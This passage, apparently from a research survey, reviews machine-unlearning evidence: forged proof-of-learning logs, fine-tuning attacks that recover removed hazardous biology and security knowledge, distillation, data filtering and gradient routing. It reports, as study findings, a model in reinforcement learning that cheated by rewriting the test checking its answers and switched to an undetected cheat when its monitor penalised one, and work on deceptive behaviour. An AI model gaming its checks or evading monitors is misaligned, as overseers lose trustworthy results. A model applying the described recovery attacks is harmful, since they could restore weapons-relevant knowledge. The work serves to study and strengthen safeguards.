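Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can prove from the weights or an ordinary training log that a developer did not use a document. They start from the fact that a training step averages over a batch of examples. The one-weight model from earlier starts at 0 and moves half of the way towards each number. In a batch of 4 and 2, the numbers would separately move the weight by 2 and 1, so it moves by their average, 1.5. A batch of 5 and 1 also moves it by 1.5, the average of 2.5 and 0.5. Someone who sees only the final weight can't tell whether the developer used the 4.

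A *proof of learning* is a log in which the developer records checkpoints, the batch for each step and the training settings. An auditor reruns some of the steps and checks that each leads to the next recorded checkpoint. The auditor has to accept a small error because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

Jia, Thudi and others had designed such logs to catch people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief would have to invent the model's entire training history. But a developer who wants to fake a deletion has the real history, and only needs to replace each batch in the log that contained the patient's page with another batch that causes almost the same step. The checkpoints stay the same, the page no longer appears in the log, and every step still passes when rerun.

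Large batches make forging easier, because their average updates are close to the overall mean. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the chance that a batch of b random examples gives an update further than ε from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). Two updates within ε of the mean differ by at most 2ε. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each step to be forged, they drew random batches without the unwanted example and kept the one whose update was closest to the recorded one. With batches of 1,000, the error was about 10<sup>−6</sup>, not counting differences between hardware. It stayed below 10<sup>−4</sup> even when they drew from a sixtieth of the data.

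They conclude that a developer's only auditable claim about unlearning is that it followed a particular procedure designed to allow outside checks. Forbidding changes to a log would not be enough, because the developer could present the forged log as the record of a new run. They suggest *verifiable computation*, which lets an outsider confirm exactly which data went into a calculation. But a developer could still run the calculation on the substitute batches, so auditors would also need some control over where the data came from.

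The experiment covers single training steps in one small image model, and Thudi and colleagues leave language models to future work. In a language model, a web page with a rare name and a ten-digit number may cause an update that no other batch closely matches. The researchers also observe that if a developer can plausibly deny having used an example, training may have leaked little about it. Weights can't strictly prove that a developer used a document, but they can provide very strong evidence. When a model reproduces pages of a book word for word, hardly anyone will believe that it learned them from unrelated text, but there is no comparable evidence that a developer did not use a document.

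A stricter check would make forgery harder. The forger depends on the auditor accepting a small error, but in Abdullah X's replay experiments, every weight matched exactly. An auditor with the same software and hardware could therefore require an exact match and reject a batch that was merely similar. So far, though, exact replay has worked only on single chips.

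## How much further training brings removed knowledge back

An auditor who holds a model's weights can train the model a little more and see whether removed knowledge returns. Suppose a developer has unlearned the patient's page, which listed her random ten-digit number. The auditor fine-tunes the model on other people's medical notes and then asks for her number. If the model gives it, the weights must still have held it, because the notes didn't contain it and the chance of guessing ten random digits is negligible.

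Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so these experiments bear directly on the promise "Nobody can get it out of this model". A developer also can't honestly claim to have removed a fact if a little training on other material brings it back, because the fact was only suppressed.

### Relative relearning cost

Recovery is harder to interpret when the new data contain some of the removed material, because the model may be learning it afresh. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that the number of training steps doesn't show whether this is happening without a baseline. The relative relearning cost uses a model that never had the knowledge as that baseline.

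Suppose this never-taught model needs 1,000 steps to reach 60% on a biology test. If the unlearned model gets there in 20 steps, its relative relearning cost is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.02, and the weights probably still held most of what the test requires. If it needs 950 steps, the ratio is 0.95, and an attacker saves only 50 steps. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example because unlearning damaged the model so badly that it now learns everything slowly, so a high ratio is a good result only if the model still works.

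Testers give the same further training to a model that had a fact removed and a model that was never taught it, then compare their scores. If the new training data don't contain the fact at all, the never-taught model will not learn it, however long it trains.

The result also depends on how well the tester trains the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tried five training algorithms on the same unlearned models. Three of the algorithms did not bring back the removed answers in any model, one of them because it ruined the models. A developer who had tried only those three could have reported, accurately but misleadingly, that none of the removed answers came back.

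### Facts that the new data don't contain

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. For example, a developer might try to make a model forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the model's training data, and therefore its original weights, would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the date only if the weights after unlearning would be the same either way, apart from the randomness of training. The weights and the date then have zero mutual information.

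Nobody can measure this directly in a large model. Deeb and Roger instead collected questions for which knowing some of the answers doesn't help in guessing the rest. One set asks for the years of twentieth-century events, another covers MMLU subjects with little in common, and a third comes from WMDP, the hazardous knowledge benchmark, with overlapping questions removed. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions and made an 8-billion-weight Llama model unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth.

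They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, with settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The paper's abstract calls this a share of the accuracy before unlearning, but the calculation uses the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. That comparison is fairer because retraining also teaches the question format. However, the rate counts lucky guesses as recovery. If the original model scores 64% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 56%, the rate is 88%, but a model that only guessed among four options would still have a rate of 39%. Measured from the guessing level, the recovery is about 80%.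 Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

Deeb and Roger also made up people with random birth years, which a model can learn only through fine-tuning. After training on four of the five parts of this data, a model that had never seen these birth years reached at most 31.2% on the fifth, so the retraining taught it little about the held-out people. When a model was first taught the birth years and then made to unlearn them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on TOFU, whose invented authors also enter the model through fine-tuning, can make a method look better than it would be at removing what a model learned from a web page in pretraining.

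The researchers checked that their test can detect hidden knowledge by building a model that they knew contained it. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. But a model that passes the test may still hold the facts. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some may not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide it into unrelated facts.

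Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used looser hints. In one test, a small model had unlearned everything about ten TOFU authors. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, has two books, *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Asked to name the second, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After training on questions that mentioned only the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan". In another test, a model recovered the name Hermione Granger after training on Harry Potter passages that never mention her. In both tests, the success rate exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell as the unlearning went on longer.

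The same team also took models that had unlearned hazardous biology and trained them on general paragraphs based on public online articles, after checking that these did not answer any test question directly. GPT-4 then rated the models' written answers. For one question about influenza, the rating was 8 before unlearning, 1 afterwards, and 8 again after training on two public articles. In a similar test, training on general descriptions of the main characters led a model to recite passages of a Harry Potter novel that it had memorised and then unlearned.

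### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Some models don't recover removed knowledge with further training. Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief training restores the original score and irreversible if the score stays low. They made a model with 6 billion weights unlearn research abstracts and code, in either a single request or 100 successive ones, and then trained it on the removed text. In the table, "strong" unlearning used a learning rate six times that of "gentle" unlearning. Each cell gives accuracy on the forget set, then on the retain set.

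| Unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79% / 66% | – |
| Gradient ascent, one request, gentle | 60% / 51% | 77% / 66% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, gentle | 9% / 6% | 80% / 65% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests, strong | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |
| NPO, 100 requests, strong | 38% / 38% | 57% / 46% |

A model that looked ruined after 100 gently applied requests to remove knowledge recovered completely with further training. It was one of the models whose main activation patterns had survived the removal. Where strong gradient ascent had changed those patterns, further training failed to bring the knowledge back.

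A developer would want the forgetting to be irreversible for the forget set alone. Xu and colleagues define this case separately, but none of their main results achieves it. The models that could not regain the removed text had also lost much of what they should have kept. A model's failure to regain removed text may therefore show only that the developer damaged the model overall.

### Tests that teach the model new information

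Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests of this kind can't support the conclusions drawn from them, mainly because information that the test itself put into the model can be counted as recovered. The team includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional writers in TOFU and tested a model released before TOFU existed, which could not have known about them. After they fine-tuned the model on 100 to 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose significantly, although it had never seen those. They attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark. Someone testing a model that had undergone unlearning would have seen the same rise and concluded that the unlearning had failed.

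Prompts can carry information as well. In earlier work, researchers had searched for a string of 100 tokens that made an unlearned model answer about 55% of nearly 1,300 biology questions correctly. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

Each token is one of about 32,000, or about 15 bits, so the string can hold about 1,500 bits, enough in principle to contain the answers. That doesn't show that it did contain them, and the researchers had optimised the string on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore added an experiment. They overfitted a small model to the test questions and used it to find a string. Adding that string to the questions raised the accuracy of the original small model, without this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

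The second objection is that the result depends on the form of the answer. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model picked the right letter for 53.9% of the biology questions but wrote the right answer for only 26.3%. Fine-tuning similarly restored the letter scores of models unlearned with NPO, but not their scores when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answers. Models also relearned from fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning, so a tester who doesn't know that format may miss knowledge that is still there. Tests can therefore make real removal look like failure, or suppression look like removal. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test supplies, and report results for several answer formats.

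The first objection mostly doesn't apply to Deeb and Roger's main result, because they chose unrelated facts and checked the birthdays on a model that had never been trained on them. They couldn't do that check for facts from pretraining. They also used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so they showed that the models could pick the right answers but not that the models could write them.

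Retraining in Hu and colleagues' experiment with book titles also couldn't have taught the model the answer, since nothing in *Promise by the Seine* reveals the title *Le Petit Sultan*. Their influenza example is weaker evidence. The unlearned model had produced garbled text, and GPT-4 rated how relevant an answer was to the question, so two articles on the subject may have raised the rating by supplying some general knowledge and restoring the model's ability to write a sentence. Xu and colleagues retrained on the removed text itself and didn't compare the result to a model never taught that text, so their design can't separate recovered knowledge from new learning. After 100 gentle requests, accuracy on that text ended slightly above the original, so the model probably learned some of it anew.

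Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Jakub Łucki and others took a model unlearned with RMU and trained it on five examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. That is about 400 more correct answers, far too many for five examples to have taught. The critique by Feng and colleagues is a good reason to distrust exact recovery figures, especially from TOFU, but it doesn't overturn the finding that common methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights.

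### Sentence form and dominant components

Training on text about other subjects can restore what a model has unlearned, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the form of sentences. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on the same topic as the removed material had restored it best. But BLUR's datasets differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained models on every dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

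They then separated topic from form. A model had unlearned ten TOFU authors, and the test was whether it would give some of these authors' full names. One relearning set asked about the same authors' birthplaces and occupations. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. To compare the wording, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another:

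similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

The questions about other authors' names shared the test questions' sentence form and averaged 0.45 in similarity to them, compared with 0.23 for the questions on the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-topic questions brought back no names, but training on the questions with the same form restored them after a few steps. Only an exact full name counted as recovered, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the names from the new data.

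This suggests that unlearning partly teaches a model not to complete a certain kind of sentence, and that training on other sentences of that kind reverses this. Yoon and colleagues propose *syntactic diversification*, which means rewriting the forget set in many forms before unlearning it. They report that this makes relearning less effective, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to other abilities.

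Form doesn't explain every case. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies methods that, like RMU, redirect activations. A few samples related to the forget set fully restored the knowledge, but unrelated samples did not.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause in the activations. When a model reads the forget set, its activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A few *dominant components*, the directions with the most variation, account for most of the differences between texts, and a long tail of *minor components* accounts for the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. For a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses in one component:

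share reversed ≈ 1 − e<sup>−cσ²T</sup>

Here σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 3% of the change in the second.

Their method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), subtracts the average activation direction and the dominant components before calculating the forgetting loss, so training has to change the minor ones. They combined it with three other methods: RMU; *MLP Breaking*, which, like circuit breaking, turns activations away from their old direction; and *CIR*, by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, which removes the dominant components from the gradients. They used Deeb and Roger's design on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. In the table, "after" means after retraining on four fifths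 of the questions, and the general knowledge score is from the model that unlearned biology.

| Method | Computer security: before → after | Biology: before → after | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58% | 64% | 65% |
| RMU | 29% → 55% | 27% → 50% | 46% |
| RMU with MCU | 29% → 54% | 28% → 49% | 47% |
| MLP Breaking | 27% → 56% | 30% → 59% | 59% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20% → 37% | 22% → 30% | 65% |
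| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 26% → 32% | 23% → 26% | 65% |

MCU hardly helps on its own in these tests, and CIR brings most of the improvement. Together they keep both scores near the guessing level of 25% with almost no loss of general knowledge. This still fits the explanation, because CIR also steers training away from the dominant components. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of randomly chosen directions instead, accuracy on computer security after retraining was 38%, no better than without MCU.

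The biology result depends on how many components the method subtracts. When it subtracted two instead of eight, accuracy after retraining was 37%. The simplified theory also predicts that enough relearning will reverse the minor changes, although Xiao and colleagues argue that training on mixed examples can't reliably reconstruct them.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never been taught something has lost the knowledge. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model, on both English and Korean, until their predictions were almost the same. By any test of behaviour, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they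 trained both models on Korean text, it learned Korean much faster than the English-only model did. A similar experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the skills to be removed, gave the same result.

A developer who relies on retrain equivalence has a problem, because two models can give the same answers today while one needs far less training to regain the removed ability. Matching behaviour can therefore support a promise about what the model outputs, but not about what someone can recover from its weights.

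Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random weights to imitate the outputs of the never-taught model, a technique called *distillation*. The new model behaved like the never-taught model and relearned Korean about as slowly. A real developer has no never-taught model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The teachers relearned quickly, but their students, which started from random weights, relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Worse teachers produced students that resisted relearning less well. In arithmetic, this happened with a teacher that RMU had left with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 7% on multiplication and division.

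Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model only partly, by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

Here β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model is lost. When α is near 0, the model keeps most of its old weights and needs little repair. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. At UNDO's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining required.

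That percentage counts only training steps, but in each step of distillation the teacher has to process the text too. By the rule that training takes six operations per weight per token and running a model takes two, a teacher of the same size adds a third to the computation, which would bring the total to about 80–107% of retraining. UNDO's clearer advantage is that it needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires checking all of it. Developers often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, so unlearning the large model first adds little to the cost.

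The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge. A model with 2 billion weights relearned biology and computer security more slowly after UNDO, but its general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### How long the newest methods hold

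Chen and colleagues trained unlearned models and a model never taught the removed answers for up to ten passes, so their results allow a rough calculation of how much training each needs to learn those answers. They used a Llama model with 1 billion weights that had unlearned 10% of TOFU's fictional authors, and retrained it on the removed answers together with the retain set. The table gives *extraction strength*, the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself. A score of 0.75 means that the model can complete the answer when given only the first quarter.

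| Training | Never taught | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 pass | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 passes | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 5 passes | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 10 passes | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness before training | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

FRP, the team's own method, sets 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero. It chooses large weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

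The never-taught model takes ten passes to reach a score of 0.37. If scores rise evenly between measurements, RMU reaches it within one pass, NPO after about 4.5 and FRP after about 5.5. They therefore need less than 10%, about 45% and about 55% of the training that the never-taught model needs. For a target of 0.13, which the never-taught model reaches in five passes, the shares fall to about 4%, 16% and 23%. A developer that had used FRP could truthfully say, "An attacker will need less training to recover half of a typical removed answer from this model than from one that never saw it." It should add that the model lost about a third of its usefulness. When Chen and colleagues compared FRP and RMU at equal usefulness, extraction strength rose 1.9 to 4.9 times less with FRP than with RMU.

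Whether unlearning appears to have worked can depend on the data used for relearning. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights unlearned with RMU, extraction strength rose only from 0.03 to 0.06 after training on the retain set alone, but rose to 0.81 when the training data also included the removed answers. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that BLADE, which did best on TOFU in ordinary tests of forgetting, also gets worse after one pass over the forget set.

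*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds a similar pattern for hazardous knowledge. With a modest amount of further training, a model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over biology and computer security. Some other models regained little, mainly because they had stopped working properly.

Resistance to relearning can also fail suddenly. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) concerns a behaviour, deception, rather than knowledge. A model hardened against relearning was deceptive in only 2–3% of test cases after training on ten examples of deception, but in 88% after training on twenty-five. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage to existing unlearning methods, which reduces recovery even when the attacker retrains every weight. Recovery still increases with the share of removed material in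 the retraining data.

Two papers from November 2026 report stronger results with versions of NPO. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model that had unlearned hazardous biology scored only 26%, about what guessing would give, after three passes of relearning, and 36% after relearning on 60 samples. Such scores need to be read alongside a measure of the model's general usefulness. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary NPO to remove computer security knowledge from the same model, it also resisted relearning, but its general knowledge had already fallen to the guessing level.

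*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how each training step updates the weights. With this change, a model unlearned with NPO stayed close to a never-taught model throughout relearning, but that test used only a tenth of the forget set. Chen and colleagues ran a longer test on the full set. After one pass, ordinary NPO was also fairly close to the never-taught model, at 0.14 against 0.07, but by the tenth pass the gap had widened to 0.82 against 0.37.

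## Keeping hazardous knowledge out before training

In most of these comparisons, the model that had never seen the removed material was the slowest to learn it. Developers can produce such a model deliberately by filtering the training data. If the developer finds and removes all the hazardous material, an attacker gets no head start, and the relative relearning cost is one by definition. Finding it all is hard, and the developer has to do so before paying for the training run.

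### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce models with 6.9 billion weights that lack the biology WMDP tests for but are otherwise normal. Their filter works in three steps:

1. A large language model reads 24,453 biology papers from WMDP's forget set and lists their technical terms.
2. Software searches every training document for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data, as about 92% of the web documents did.
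3. A classifier reads each remaining document and estimates how likely it is to contain hazardous biology. The developer drops documents that score above a threshold. The classifier is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples.

Searching for words takes little compute, and the classifier processes only the few documents that the search picks out. Filtering used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training did. It took a larger share of chip time, at 2,900 chip-hours (about a day and a half on 80 chips) compared with 15,600 to train one model. But a developer can filter the data once and train several models on it.

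For the version with the strongest filter, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every document that the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage only and dropped 4.96% of the documents there. Both versions lose a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of what it flags is harmless.

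The usual WMDP score is a poor measure of success, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder test, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still scored higher in ordinary multiple choice than models treated with circuit breaking. The team measured no loss of ability outside biology.

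### How much the filter withstands

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores, which suggests the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

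The attack still used only 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and real weapons knowledge may be harder to collect. A developer that filters its data ends up with such a collection, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release theirs.

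*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that in short attacks the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can disappear or reverse.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes such text, wherever the text comes from. But when the team first trained the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstracts, no defence worked, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

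How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who can find the right paper already has the information, though a model may help them understand it. For a closed-weight model, this can even be an advantage, because the developer can give approved researchers a library of restricted papers and withhold it from everyone else.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be rude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

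### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents is crude. One page in a common training set praises hydroponic farming and mentions in passing that vegetables can carry salmonella. A document filter must either keep the medical remark or remove the farming text along with it. Models can learn from many such scattered remarks, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

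In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject to keep. To label the tokens, they split a larger model's activations into thousands of features and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set. The more effective of their two variants replaced each medical token with a placeholder, and the model never learned to predict the original token.

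They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering did. For the largest model, they report a 7,000-fold slowdown from token filtering, compared with about 30-fold from document filtering. This means the token-filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The figure appears to involve some extrapolation, because their largest model took only about 900 times as much computation as their smallest, if computation grows with weights times tokens.

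The slowdown is also a poor guide to how much training an attack would take. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. An attacker doesn't have to repeat the pretraining, because the filtered model was already trained on the language and most of the neighbouring science.

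Labelling errors weaken the filter considerably. Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that the first few errors did the most damage. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text. The model then loses some of its other knowledge, although this affects larger models less because they learn more from the text that remains.

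### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

*Gradient routing* keeps the hazardous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Alex Cloud and others proposed it in 2024. In Shilov and colleagues' version, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as hazardous, the model uses all its weights, but training changes only the reserved ones.
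- On text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the others learn to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, training changes all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that missed documents do less harm. Once the reserved weights specialise in virology, training on an unlabelled page about viruses mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model of 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. If a filter had missed those tokens, the model would have been trained on all of them in the ordinary way. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would have made it, which is less than 1%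 of the unlabelled amount.

They also trained a 254-million-weight model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps. Their method required about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

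In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject its own removable module. Their 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting different modules produced versions that closely matched models trained separately on filtered data and took a fifth of the training computation. The match held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the two largest sizes were each trained only once.

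When half of the training text had no labels, the modules kept knowledge out better than filtering did. Without them, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85%, because it had learned from the unlabelled half. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

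The latest work applies the idea to larger models, but targets behaviour instead of knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Their monitor detected only one way of cheating. When they penalised that one, the model switched to another, which it used about 26% of the time. With gradient routing, the model cheated freely during training but almost stopped once they deleted the reserved weights. A variant of the method also worked on a model with 32 billion weights.

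A developer that uses gradient routing cannot truthfully promise, as it could with filtering, that hazardous text did not influence the model. In the 800-million-weight test, about half of the batches on restricted subjects also changed the shared weights. Even when labelled hazardous text changes only the reserved weights, those weights help predict unlabelled text and so affect what the other weights learn from it. The developer also has to delete the reserved weights before releasing the model. If it only switches them off, anyone can switch them back on.

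### Whether larger models resist better

The largest model in these filtering tests has 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest models in use, so it is unclear whether the results hold at that larger scale.

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that, before any attack, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as the models get larger. Increasing a model's size adds more to its knowledge of the subject if its training data was unfiltered.

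The evidence on attacks is less consistent. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medicine out of the training data for models of four sizes, then fine-tuned each on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. The RMU models were also trained on filtered data.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
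|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Document filtering alone was no more effective in larger models. The largest model had trained on about nine times as much text as the smallest, so the fine-tuning attack fell from roughly 0.006% of the amount of pretraining text to 0.0005%. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need proportionally less fine-tuning to recover the filtered capability. These token counts are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the attacks had different targets. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, which is easier than learning to answer questions about them.

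DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's own method, does work better on larger models. During pretraining on the filtered data, it regularly inserts a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. For the largest model, the attack then took 20 times as long as it did after filtering alone, though the model also did somewhat worse on biology questions. Because DETER trains the model on hazardous documents, if only to make it worse at predicting them, a developer that uses it cannot truthfully say "We never trained on this material."

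Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of language, with up to 3 billion weights. Even with this plain filtering, undoing the effect took more computation in larger models, both in total and as a share of pretraining. Undoing it in the largest model still cost at most about $80 in chip time.

We can't safely extrapolate from this to a frontier model. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from examples in the prompt.

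### Deriving what the filter left out

A strong model might also infer the missing knowledge from the data that remains. A filter removes only what documents contain, so Bogen and colleagues' distinction between observed and latent information matters here. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

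What the protein models trained without viral proteins learned from other proteins partly carried over to viral ones. As these models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they still got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, improving 36% as much as the unfiltered models did.

Cryptography offers a more striking case, although it doesn't involve filtered models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that its researchers found with one of its models. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Another works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses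 in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

A filter can only remove descriptions of attacks that have already been published. These models presumably trained on a great deal of published cryptography, so the discoveries don't show what a model could do without it. But to prevent such discoveries by filtering, a developer might have to exclude both the cryptography and much of the mathematics behind it, and the model would lose many legitimate uses.

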